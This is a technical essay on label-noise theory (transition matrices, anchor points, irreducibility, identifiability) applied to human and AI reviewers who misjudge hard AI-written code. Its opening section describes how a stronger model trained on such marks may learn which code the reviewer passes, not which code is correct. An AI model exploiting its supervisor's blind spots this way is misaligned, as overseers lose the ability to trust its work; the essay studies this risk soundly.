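# Do human errors on hard inputs break the anchor-point and irreducibility conditions?

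## True labels, supervisor labels and when one reveals the other

Learning from noisy labels is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with examples whose recorded answers are sometimes wrong. A learner, usually a computer model, has to work out a rule for the correct answers without knowing which recorded ones are mistakes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, sensor failures and deliberate manipulation among the sources of wrong answers. A family of theorems gives conditions under which a learner can still recover the correct rule. Those conditions matter for AI oversight, where people increasingly have to judge work they cannot fully check.

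Suppose a reviewer reads AI-written code and marks each piece "correct" or "faulty". The reviewer is nearly always right about short, plain functions, but longer functions sometimes contain subtle faults, and the reviewer passes many of them. If a developer then trains a stronger model on these marks, hoping it will learn which code is correct, it may instead learn which code the reviewer passes.

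Real reviewers do have this weakness. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion: a line of code that states what the function's output must satisfy and raises an error if it does not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and the programmers had to decide whether each one was right. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as a coin would have done, and they rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. The widest gap came on a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists. There 92% accepted the correct assertion and only 10% caught the incorrect one, which fails when the first list repeats an element that the second also contains. (Each assertion drew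 about 14 judgments on average, so the figures for a single one are rough.)

Such marks have gone into the training of deployed models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied the paid reviewers whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code, but caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

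Suppose now that the developer could buy unlimited marks. Some of the error in marks is random, and more marks average it out. If the truth would then be clear, the developer needs only a sufficient budget and good algorithms. If it would not, no budget is large enough, and what the model learns about the disputed code depends on the developer's assumptions or on other evidence. Testing the model on fresh marks does not solve this problem, because they measure only its disagreement rate. Diochnos distinguishes a rule's disagreement rate, which is how often it departs from the labels of a possibly faulty source, from its risk, which is how often it departs from the truth.

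If every mark flips with the same probability f, below one half, the rule that agrees best with the marks is still the best rule. A rule that is wrong on a share r of the items disagrees with the marks at a rate of f + (1 − 2f)r. At f = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the marks, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the items disagrees with 26%. But on the faulty assertion about the two lists, a rule that wrongly passes it disagrees with only 10% of the marks, while a rule that correctly rejects it disagrees with 90%.

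### The quantities

An input x is the item someone has to judge, in the form the learner sees. In the running case, it is a piece of code with its specification. The true label Y is the correct answer for that input, here "correct" or "faulty", and the learner does not see it. The supervisor label Ỹ is the answer a human or a weak model gives, and it may be wrong.

The clean posterior η(x) lists the probability of each true label given the input, P(Y = i | X = x). Code with a precise specification either meets it or does not, so the probability is 1 for one label and 0 for the other. A value strictly between 0 and 1 means the label is ambiguous even given everything the learner sees, as it would be if the learner saw the code without the specification. The noisy posterior η̃(x) lists the probability of each supervisor label given the input, P(Ỹ = j | X = x). This is approximately the share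 of reviewers who would choose each label if a great many from the same pool marked x.

The transition matrix T(x) holds the supervisor's error rates. Its entry in row i and column j is P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x), the probability that a true label i receives supervisor label j at input x, so each row sums to 1. With two labels, two numbers fill the table. Write e₊(x) for the chance that the supervisor fails a correct piece and e₋(x) for the chance that the supervisor passes a faulty one:

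| | Supervisor says "correct" | Supervisor says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 1 − e₊(x) | e₊(x) |
| Truly faulty | e₋(x) | 1 − e₋(x) |

The programmers' answers give an e₋(x) of about 0.9 for the incorrect assertion about the two lists. When an input has a definite answer, only one row of its matrix applies. The other row describes how the supervisor would have labelled the input if it had belonged to the other class, which we can't observe directly.

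Noise is class-dependent when T(x) is the same matrix for every input, and instance-dependent when it varies with the input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) links class-dependent noise to confusion between similar classes, as in crowdsourced image labelling, and instance-dependent noise to settings where accuracy depends on the quality or difficulty of the item, with medical image diagnosis as the standard example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that class-dependent noise gives every example of a class the same chance of a wrong label, although harder or degraded examples are more likely to get one. The code reviewer's errors are instance-dependent, like those in medical diagnosis, but "hard" covers several different things, which the next section separates.

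One identity connects the three quantities. A supervisor label j can arise from any true label i, so its probability is the sum over all of them:

P(Ỹ = j | X = x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) · P(Y = i | X = x), or in matrix form η̃(x) = T(x)ᵀ η(x).

The noisy posterior is the transposed transition matrix times the clean posterior. With two labels, the probability that x passes is (1 − e₊(x)) times the probability that it is correct, plus e₋(x) times the probability that it is faulty.

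If the learner is given T(x) and the matrix is invertible, it can invert the identity to compute the clean posterior from the noisy one. Many algorithms do this, as Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*. Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, place this case at one end of a scale, where a known, invertible error process completely determines the distribution of the true variable. At the other end, with no assumptions about the errors, the observed proxy does not constrain that distribution at all. Intermediate assumptions, such as a cap on the total share of errors, confine it to a range.

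A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, apply this idea to a single input. The unknown pair T(x) and η(x) is identifiable if no other pair produces the same observations, except one that results from swapping the names of the classes throughout. Such a swap is harmless in many statistical problems, but for the developer it would exchange "correct" and "faulty". Even with a theorem that identifies everything "up to relabelling", the developer therefore needs some further reason to believe that the marks are the right way round.

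In most training sets, each input has only one supervisor label, which is not enough to determine the noisy posterior η̃(x) at that input. A learner can still estimate η̃(x) by fitting a model across many similar inputs. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the learner knows η̃(x) exactly at every input, which is the most it could learn from unlimited single labels.

### One label per input settles nothing by itself

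Suppose the noisy posterior for a piece of code is 0.7, meaning that seven in ten reviewers would pass it. Liu and colleagues give two explanations. The code may be certainly correct, with reviewers wrongly failing it 30% of the time. Or there may be a 70% chance that it is correct, with reviewers failing correct code 10% of the time and passing faulty code 23.3% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.7. The same formula also allows a third explanation, which should worry the developer more, that the code is certainly faulty and seven in ten reviewers miss the fault.

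| Reading of the 0.7 | Probability that the code is correct | Chance that a correct piece passes | Chance that a faulty piece passes | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly correct, 30% errors | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous, fewer errors | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.233 | 0.7 |
| Certainly faulty, 70% errors | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The readings call for different actions. If the code is certainly correct, the model should learn to pass it despite the three dissenters. If it is certainly faulty, the model should learn to reject it, as the dissenters did. If it is ambiguous, nobody can do better than 70% confidence from the input alone, and paying for a better reviewer of the same input would be a waste. Single labels do not show whether the supervisor finds the input difficult or the input itself leaves the answer open.

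The programmers' answers about the two lists are close to a real example of this. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, and of those who saw the incorrect one, 90% did. A learner given only those two numbers has no grounds for treating the assertions differently.

This doesn't depend on the value 0.7 or on there being two labels. In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) take an input with three possible labels and a noisy posterior of 25%, 45% and 30%, and show that two different transition matrices can produce it. With one matrix, the clean posterior is about 18%, 59% and 23%; with the other, it is about 13%, 70% and 17%. The second label is the most likely in both cases, so the ambiguity wouldn't matter here to a learner that only needed the most likely label. In general, though, the most likely label can differ between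 matrices that fit the same noisy posterior.

That follows from a construction in an appendix to Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*. Choose any clean posterior η(x) whatever. Then let every row of T(x) equal the noisy posterior η̃(x). Each row sums to 1, so the matrix is a legitimate one, and the identity gives

T(x)ᵀ η(x) = η̃(x) · Σᵢ ηᵢ(x) = η̃(x),

because the entries of η(x) sum to 1. The chosen posterior fits exactly. Nothing links one input to another in this argument, so it works for all inputs at once. Take any proposed true labelling of all the code in the training set, including the one that calls every correct program faulty and every faulty program correct. Some T(x) turns that labelling into precisely the marks that the developer has.

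An obvious objection is that no one would hire the constructed supervisor, because with all rows equal, its labels at a given input don't depend on the true label. It seems fair to require that supervisor labels be informative at every input. For two labels, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* imposes the usual form of this requirement, e₊(x) + e₋(x) < 1, which means that an input is more likely to pass if it is correct than if it is faulty.

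The requirement that labels be informative rules out very little. Let q be the observed share of passes, strictly between 0 and 1, and let p be any proposed probability of correctness. For a small enough positive d, the supervisor could pass correct pieces at rate q + (1 − p)d and faulty ones at rate q − pd. The correct rate exceeds the faulty rate by d, so the labels are informative, and the weighted average of the two rates is still q. All three rows of the table above have this form, with d equal to 0.4, two thirds and 0.2. Informativeness only requires that a supervisor pass correct pieces at a higher rate than faulty ones, so the supervisor can still be wrong more often than right. In the last row, the supervisor is wrong on this input seven times in ten. The requirement determines the probability of correctness only when the marks are unanimous.

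Choosing the simplest candidate may also fail to identify the true labels. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do, when they do not always act sensibly. Behaviour comes from preferences and a way of planning, much as supervisor labels come from true labels and a way of erring. They prove that behaviour has no unique decomposition into preferences and planning, and that a reasonable rule favouring simpler decompositions does not single out the true one from others that would lead to bad decisions. The theorem does not automatically carry over to label noise, but a reviewer who overlooks a certain kind of fault and a specification that permits it can be about equally simple to describe.

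The same gap appears in weak-to-strong training, in which developers train a capable model on a weaker model's labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) use numerical scores instead of classes, so each supervisor's score is the true value plus an error. Adding any function h to the true value and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Li and Cai call this point elementary, but they show that it can change a decision. They describe two worlds that no one can tell apart without true labels. In one, a student trained on a given supervisor's scores has a mean squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's; in the other, the student's error is 1 higher. Any procedure that must predict without true labels whether training will help is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

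Statisticians have known about the general problem for years. In 2019, Xia and colleagues stated that the instance-dependent matrix is non-identifiable without further assumptions, and they restricted themselves to the class-dependent one. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a new structural assumption, still describes the non-identifiability of T(x) as a core challenge. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent, informative labels for the same input are enough to identify T(x), a result discussed in a later section. With only one label per input, identifying T(x) requires an assumption.

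### Assumptions about the supervisor and assumptions about the classes

The classical theorems rest on three assumptions. Class-level transition means that T(x) is the same matrix T for every input, so the supervisor's errors depend only on the true class. The anchor-point assumption is that each class has at least one input that certainly belongs to it, meaning the input's clean posterior for that class is 1. Mutual irreducibility means that neither class's distribution over inputs can be written as a mixture containing a positive share of the other's.

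Class-level transition is a strong constraint because it applies the same error rates to every input, but it is not enough on its own to determine those rates. Suppose that the share of reviewers who pass a piece of code ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across the training set. Reviewers who err 20% of the time on both classes would produce this range if the clean probability of correctness runs from 0 to 1. Reviewers who err 10% of the time would produce it if the clean probability runs from 0.125 to 0.875. Reviewers who never err would also produce it if the code itself is ambiguous, with a clean probability that runs from 0.2 to 0.8. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) describes the full set of transition matrices that are consistent with the noisy labels.

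Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* by changing the class distributions. They mix a small share of one class's distribution into the true distribution of the other, adjust the error rates to compensate, and obtain exactly the same observations.

Anchor points and irreducibility close this gap. If some code is certainly correct and some is certainly faulty, the clean probability must reach both 1 and 0. Of the three explanations, only the one with 20% errors meets this requirement. If the two classes are mutually irreducible, the blended distribution is ruled out.

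However, class-level transition describes the supervisor, while anchor points and mutual irreducibility describe the true classes and how they are distributed over the inputs, and are defined without reference to a supervisor. Replacing a reviewer who errs only on long functions with one who is equally careless on every function can make class-level transition go from false to true. The anchor points stay the same, because whether a function certainly meets its specification doesn't depend on who reviews it. Keeping the same reviewer but hiding the specifications from the learner can remove anchor points, because code whose status was certain becomes ambiguous.

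Evidence that people err mostly on hard inputs is evidence about class-level transition. It cannot by itself show that anchor points are missing or that irreducibility fails. An assertion in the code may still be an anchor point even if nine in ten programmers misjudge it. But the theorems need these conditions together with class-level transition. At an anchor point, the noisy posterior equals one row of T(x) at that input, and the learner can safely use that row for other inputs only if transition is class-level. Both conditions are also defined in terms of the clean posterior, which the learner does not see. Either condition can therefore hold for the true labels but be impossible to confirm from the supervisor's labels, or hold but no longer be enough to recover the true labels.

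## How human errors depend on difficulty

Reviewers may disagree about a piece of code because its fault is subtle, or because the code is ambiguous, which can happen when there is no specification. People call both cases hard, but the disagreement comes from reviewer error only in the first.

Supervisor difficulty is the chance that the supervisor errs on an input that has a definite answer. A more skilled or less hurried supervisor lowers the difficulty but does not change any ambiguity in the input.

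*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) illustrates ambiguity with a sentence about a bird in a cage that can talk, where "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic et al., 2024) provides an example of difficulty without ambiguity. It contains photographs of 15 animal classes that fall into four groups of look-alikes. Several users of a naturalists' website had confirmed each identification, so every picture has a definite answer. Twenty student annotators gave more than 52,000 labels, but only 67.3% were correct, and they mostly confused animals within the same group.

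The line between ambiguity and supervisor difficulty depends on what the learner sees. The photographed vehicle was either a truck or a car, but a 32-by-32-pixel picture may no longer show which. The label is ambiguous for a learner that has only the small picture, but if the learner has the original photograph and the supervisor saw only the small version, the same disagreement is supervisor difficulty.

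Some disagreement arises because the question has more than one correct answer. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, found pictures of a man holding a flatfish that the dataset labels "flatfish" and human annotators tend to label "man". Counting "man" as an error makes an easy picture look difficult.

### Guessing, leaning and majority-wrong errors

Supervisors can fail on hard inputs in quite different ways, even when every input has a definite answer. When there are only two labels, two numbers describe how a reviewer handles hard code: the share of correct pieces they pass and the share of faulty pieces they pass. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

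| Behaviour on hard code | Correct pieces that pass | Faulty pieces that pass | What most reviewers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair guessing | 50% | 50% | Split evenly |
| Guessing with a lean | 80% | 80% | Pass everything |
| Weak judgment | 65% | 35% | Get both classes right |
| Errors in one direction | 95% | 40% | Get both classes right |
| Majority-wrong on faulty code | 90% | 70% | Pass everything |

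A reviewer who guesses passes correct and faulty code at the same rate, so the marks carry no information about which is which. But people who can't tell often fall back on a default answer, so their guesses favor one side. For example, a reviewer who passes any code without an obvious fault may pass 80% of hard code. That reviewer is wrong about most of the faulty pieces, even though nothing in them was misleading.

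Errors in one direction don't have to be that severe. The Python programmers in the assertion study accepted about half of the incorrect assertions and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. Wei and colleagues' picture labellers also preferred some classes to similar ones, choosing "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer".

An error is majority-wrong when supervisors give the wrong answer more often than the right one. The incorrect assertion about the two lists is an example, since nine in ten programmers accepted it. With more than two labels, a supervisor can be wrong most of the time while the correct label still leads, provided that the wrong answers scatter. They do not always scatter. In a version of the picture task with 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found that pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars each received one particular wrong label more often than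 the right one. (One worker labelled each picture, so this describes the class as a whole and not single pictures.)

As labels accumulate, we learn how often supervisors guess independently, but the added labels reinforce systematic errors because supervisors tend to repeat them on the same input.

Whether a statistical model of labelling can represent majority-wrong errors at all depends on its formula for difficulty. Item response theory, the study of tests and test-takers, has offered such formulas since the 1960s, and Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, apply them to labelling, which they treat as a test with no answer key. Write g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. In the simplest model, a person of ability θ gets an item of difficulty β right with probability

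g(θ − β).

Someone of ability 1 is right 73% of the time at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3. Accuracy can therefore fall well below one half on hard items.

GLAD, an older model that many researchers use for crowd labels, multiplies ability by an easiness term instead of subtracting difficulty from it. The probability of a right answer is g(θ·e^γ), where γ falls as the item gets harder. The product then shrinks towards zero, so the accuracy of a person with positive ability falls towards one half but never below it. With ability 1 and e^γ = 0.1, accuracy is 52%. Fitting GLAD to reviewers' marks therefore assumes that hard code makes competent reviewers guess, and never misleads them into being wrong more often than right.

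Estimating difficulty from the labels alone has a related problem, because an item on which nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer looks like an easy item with a different answer. Wullschleger and colleagues' procedure starts from the majority vote, then alternates between updating the labels and updating the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties. On six datasets with known true labels, it usually recovered the annotators' relative abilities well, but recovered item difficulty less precisely and less consistently.

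Asking raters how difficult they find an item doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated how difficult they found each item they classified. These ratings correlated with actual error at between 0.18 and 0.31, depending on the model. Taking them into account removed at most 35% of the variance beyond what independent errors would produce, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy. People may do no better, since the programmers were about as confident on the incorrect assertions as on the correct ones.

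### Splitting an error into item, person and occasion

A wrong mark may come from a hard item, a weak reviewer or a bad afternoon. Chew and colleagues separate these with a measurement model from psychology and survey research, fields in which an observed answer is a true value plus an error. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, they write the propensity to answer correctly as

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

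Here μⱼ stands for the item's true label, βⱼ for the item's contribution to error, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σᵢⱼₜ for temporary circumstances such as tiredness. A curve like g turns the sum into a probability, so their effects add in log-odds and multiply in odds.

Their examples come from fact-checking. If two annotators both call a false claim about coffee and depression "unverifiable" on two occasions, the error comes from the item. If one of them rejects a true claim about vitamin D both times for lack of medical knowledge, the error comes from the annotator. If an annotator gets the order of Venus and Earth right one day and wrong another, the error comes from the occasion.

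When a question has no shared answer, the model assigns each annotator their own true answer, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that person's stable reading of the item. An annotator who disagrees with the group is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Chew and colleagues fitted both versions to VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, four annotators had decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later they judged all the labels and reasons without knowing who had given them. In the shared-truth version, the true label is the one with the most approvals in this second round.

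Under a shared truth, a typical label had an 18% probability of error (odds of 0.22). The standard deviations below are on the log-odds scale, and the last column converts them into error rates.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Error rate one deviation below and above the typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 10% and 32% |
| Annotator | 0.30 | 14% and 23% |
| Trial | 0.22 | 15% and 22% |

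Errors depended most on the item, but it was hard to tell from the text which items people would get wrong. Sentence length and the number of shared words predicted almost nothing. A mismatch in negation between the two sentences raised the odds of error slightly, but that effect disappeared once the model included ambiguity. The odds of error were 9.05 times as high for ambiguous items, which raises the error rate from about 6% to 35%.

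That last figure is less informative than it seems because the measure of ambiguity comes from the same judgments as the errors it predicts. An item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label as valid. The item term βⱼ also combines ambiguity with difficulty, which need to be separated here. And because the annotators' approvals define the truth, the model cannot detect an error that most of them make. If most approve a wrong label, it counts as correct and the dissenter's label counts as an error. The figure for trials also needs caution, because the two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, not two separate labeling sessions.

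The results changed when a label counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it later no longer accepted their own reason for it. The standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between annotators. The odds of error on ambiguous items were now 0.68 times those on other items. Annotators stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even where others disagreed.

A third analysis used all 7,710 judgments that annotators made of annotators' labels. The standard deviations were 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between pairs of labeller and judge, so some pairs agreed with each other more than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that several coherent readings describe this task better than one correct answer with errors around it. They studied one task with four annotators, and shared training or shortcuts could also make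 a pair agree.

The shared-truth version is the natural choice for code with a precise specification, but it may not be for an essay or advice. Where it isn't, the clean posterior is ambiguous until someone decides whose interpretation to use.

### Errors gather on particular inputs

To see whether error rates vary within a class, researchers need inputs whose true class they know. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten everyday classes, such as ships, deer and trucks. Wei and colleagues created CIFAR-10N by having three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, relabel each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

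| Labels in CIFAR-10N | Share of pictures with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 17.23% |
| Worker 2 | 18.12% |
| Worker 3 | 17.64% |
| Majority vote of the three | 9.03% |
| At least one of the three wrong | 40.21% |

Error rates like these are common. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), cites real datasets in which 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels are wrong.

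The totals are weak evidence about difficulty. If the three workers' errors were unrelated and equally likely on every picture, at least one worker would err on 44% of the pictures, and a majority vote would be wrong on 6 to 8%. The actual errors are only a little more concentrated. A small group of about 240 pictures does stand out, because all three workers chose the same wrong label for them (the workers all agreed on 60.27% of pictures but were all correct on only 59.79%). Some of these errors may come from the common confusion between cars and trucks rather than from anything peculiar to the picture.

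Wei and colleagues therefore used a neural network's internal representation of the pictures to divide each class into five clusters of similar pictures, and counted how often workers gave each label in each cluster. If errors depended only on the true class, the label frequencies would be about the same in all five clusters of deer. To find out how much the frequencies would differ by chance, they generated artificial labels with the same average error rates for each class but no dependence on the individual picture.

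The human labels differed from the artificial ones far more than two clusterings of artificial labels differed from each other (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). The exact p-value means little because its ten repetitions reuse the same human labels, but error rates within a class clearly vary.

This establishes instance dependence, which is a weaker claim than dependence on difficulty. The clusters would also differ if workers mistook dark deer for horses and pale deer for dogs equally often. Showing that errors follow difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the labels being tested.

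An earlier test had reached the same conclusion about Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing pictures in 14 classes. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, reasoned that if errors depend only on the true class, no model can foresee which particular shirts carry a wrong label. The best it can do is to recognise the true class and predict the commonest label for that class. Its rate of disagreement with fresh labels is then at least

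1 − Σᵢ wᵢ · maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the share of class i and T is the transition matrix.

They estimated this minimum at 38.17% from a smaller set of pictures with verified labels. They then trained a network on half of the pictures, and it disagreed with only 16.05% of the labels in the other half because it had learned to predict the labellers' mistakes from the pictures. Under class-level transition, the probability of a disagreement rate this low is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. That calculation treats the estimated matrix and class shares as exact, which they are not, but the estimated minimum would have to be 22 percentage points too high to explain the gap.

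Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets*, studied people under time pressure. Thirty-two students learned to recognise six kinds of scene in aerial photographs, then labelled 240 pictures, each shown for at most two seconds. Errors depended strongly on the class, with airplanes among the easiest and freeways among the hardest. In every class except beaches, a few pictures also drew unusually many errors, although Peng and colleagues identified these as outliers in a plot and did not test them formally. The students might have found the same pictures easy with more time, since difficulty depends on the conditions of judging as well as on the input.

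Models trained on such errors reproduce them. Peng and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each student's labels. For every percentage point of accuracy a student lost, the networks lost about half a point, and a network's pattern of mistakes resembled that of the student whose labels it was trained on.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained language models to tag parts of speech in tweets and replaced up to 20% of the labels with wrong ones. The models stayed accurate when the wrong labels were random or depended only on the class. When the wrong labels came from real human disagreements, accuracy on the true labels fell steadily as errors increased. With the kinds of human error that most hindered learning, measured accuracy on equally faulty test labels appeared to rise as accuracy on the true labels fell, which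 is troubling for a developer who checks a model against the supervisor's labels.

It is harder to tell how common majority-wrong errors are, because a vote among a few people can go wrong by chance. On the look-alike animals, the majority of about five annotators was wrong on roughly a fifth of the pictures. If five people chose between only two animals and were each right 67% of the time, their majority would be wrong about that often by chance alone. In the tweets that Chong and colleagues used, the crowd's majority label differed from the experts' on 20.46% of the words.

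More votes per item give better evidence. In one dataset that Wullschleger and colleagues used, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, with two possible answers and ten labels per item. The average worker was right 84% of the time. If those errors were independent and every item equally hard, a majority vote would fail on about 1% of the items, but it failed on 10.7%. Most of those failures must come from items that lead many people to the same wrong answer, or from items whose reference answer is open to dispute. A later section explains why shared errors limit what voting can do.

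These are all quick judgments about pictures or short texts, unlike overseeing expert work. A code reviewer may have to follow a long argument or find a fault that the code's author also overlooked, and may start out believing the code is right. The assertion study is much closer to this kind of work, and its worst items were far more misleading than typical pictures, but it used short functions and only a few judgments per assertion. The picture studies make class-level transition implausible for human labels in general, but they do not estimate how often the majority of experts is wrong about an item.

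### When a wrong label makes an item look hard

A developer might try to find hard inputs by looking for those that strong models get wrong. Guo (2026) tested that idea in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. People have relabelled all the pictures twice since ImageNet's release, so the original labels can be checked. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the pictures and kept the 1,892 that all of them got wrong according to the original labels.

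According to the more thorough relabelling, 61% of these apparently hard pictures had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were actually hard, in that they showed a single, correctly labelled object and no model named a class that was present.

This is because about a fifth of the wrongly labelled pictures survived the filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A classifier disagrees with a wrong label whenever it gets the picture right, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the remaining pictures when the filter uses more and better classifiers. The share was 28% when the filter was a single network. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of similar pictures, it was 67% among the pictures that all 66 classifiers failed.

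Filtering for difficulty doesn't have to collect label errors. ImageNet-A also started from pictures that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected clear ones that showed a single object. In a sample that one annotator relabelled for Guo, 10% of the decided labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. Coding benchmarks have a similar problem with errors, since faulty tests can reject correct programs.

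Even with many votes, it can be unclear whether the people or the reference label is wrong. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human votes for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and on 0.8% of them the most common vote differs from the official label. Wullschleger and colleagues treat the official label as the truth and count these pictures as majority-wrong errors, while Guo treats the vote as the truth and counts them as wrong labels in the dataset. Both studies use the same votes and official labels, so only an independent look at the pictures could settle which interpretation is right.

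A finding that labels are often wrong on "hard" inputs may be circular if "hard" means that models disagree with the labels. Such a finding supports a claim about what the supervisor finds difficult only if the true labels come from a better source than the supervisor and the measure of difficulty does not depend on the supervisor's labels.

### The four-cell example

None of these datasets combines known truth, known difficulty and known error rates for a supervisor of difficult work. The following example uses invented numbers so that all three are known. In it, correct code is positive and faulty code is negative, so a positive label is a pass.

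| Cell | Share of inputs | Supervisor's error rate | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positives | 40% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Easy negatives | 40% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Hard positives | 10% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Hard negatives | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |

The clean posterior for "positive" is 1 in both positive cells and 0 in both negative cells, so no input is ambiguous, though some are hard for the supervisor. A cell may hold any number of different inputs, as long as the supervisor has the same error rate on each. The last column is therefore the noisy posterior for "positive" at every input in the cell.

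Weighting each cell by its share, the supervisor is right

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.88

of the time. That is between the average worker in CIFAR-10N, at 82%, and the average worker in CIFAR-10H, at 95%. Of the 12 percentage points of error, 7 come from the hard positives, which are only a tenth of the inputs.

The supervisor mislabels most of those hard positives, though its error rate is lower than the programmers' was on the assertion about the two lists. The labels on hard inputs are still somewhat informative, because a hard positive is three times as likely as a hard negative to be labeled positive.

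In the example, errors on hard inputs tend to be wrong rejections, like those of a reviewer who fails long code that is difficult to follow. The programmers tended to make the opposite error and passed too much code. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" makes the example about missed faults, with the same arithmetic.

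## The assumption of one error rate per class

In the four-cell example, the supervisor errs on 5% of easy positives and 70% of hard ones. Class-level transition rules this out. It requires

P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x) = Tᵢⱼ for every input x.

For the code reviewer, this means that someone who already knows whether a piece of code is correct could not predict the reviewer's mark any better by reading the code.

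In return for this restriction, the developer has far less to find out. Two numbers describe a supervisor who chooses between two labels, and ninety describe one who chooses among ten. The developer can measure these numbers wherever it is convenient and then use them everywhere else. With two labels, inverting the identity that links the clean and noisy posteriors gives

η(x) = (η̃(x) − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋),

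where η(x) and η̃(x) now stand for the clean and noisy probabilities of "positive". Suppose reviewers fail 20% of correct code and pass 10% of faulty code. Then a piece that 80% of them pass is certainly correct, a piece that 10% pass is certainly faulty, and a piece that 45% pass has an even chance.

Neural networks usually learn through a variant called forward correction. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) sets it out formally. The model outputs probabilities for the true label. The training program multiplies them by the transposed matrix to get probabilities for the supervisor label, then scores those against the label the supervisor gave. With the right matrix and unlimited data, the best-scoring model outputs the clean posterior. The method also works with a different matrix for each input, but then someone has to supply all those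 matrices.

The assumption also implies that the correct code a reviewer passes is a random sample of all correct code. In the four-cell example, however, hard pieces make up 20% of all correct code, but only 7% of the correct code that passes and 78% of the correct code that fails.

When people make more errors on harder inputs, the assumption of one error rate per class holds only if every input in a class is equally difficult. The students who labelled aerial photographs found airplanes easier than freeways. A class-level matrix can represent that difference because each class has its own row, but it cannot represent one picture of a freeway being harder than another.

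Language models that check other models' work break the assumption in much the same way as the supervisor in the example. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge solutions to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems without seeing the answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models could solve it. On harder problems the judges recognised fewer of the correct solutions, while their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, report that the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong.

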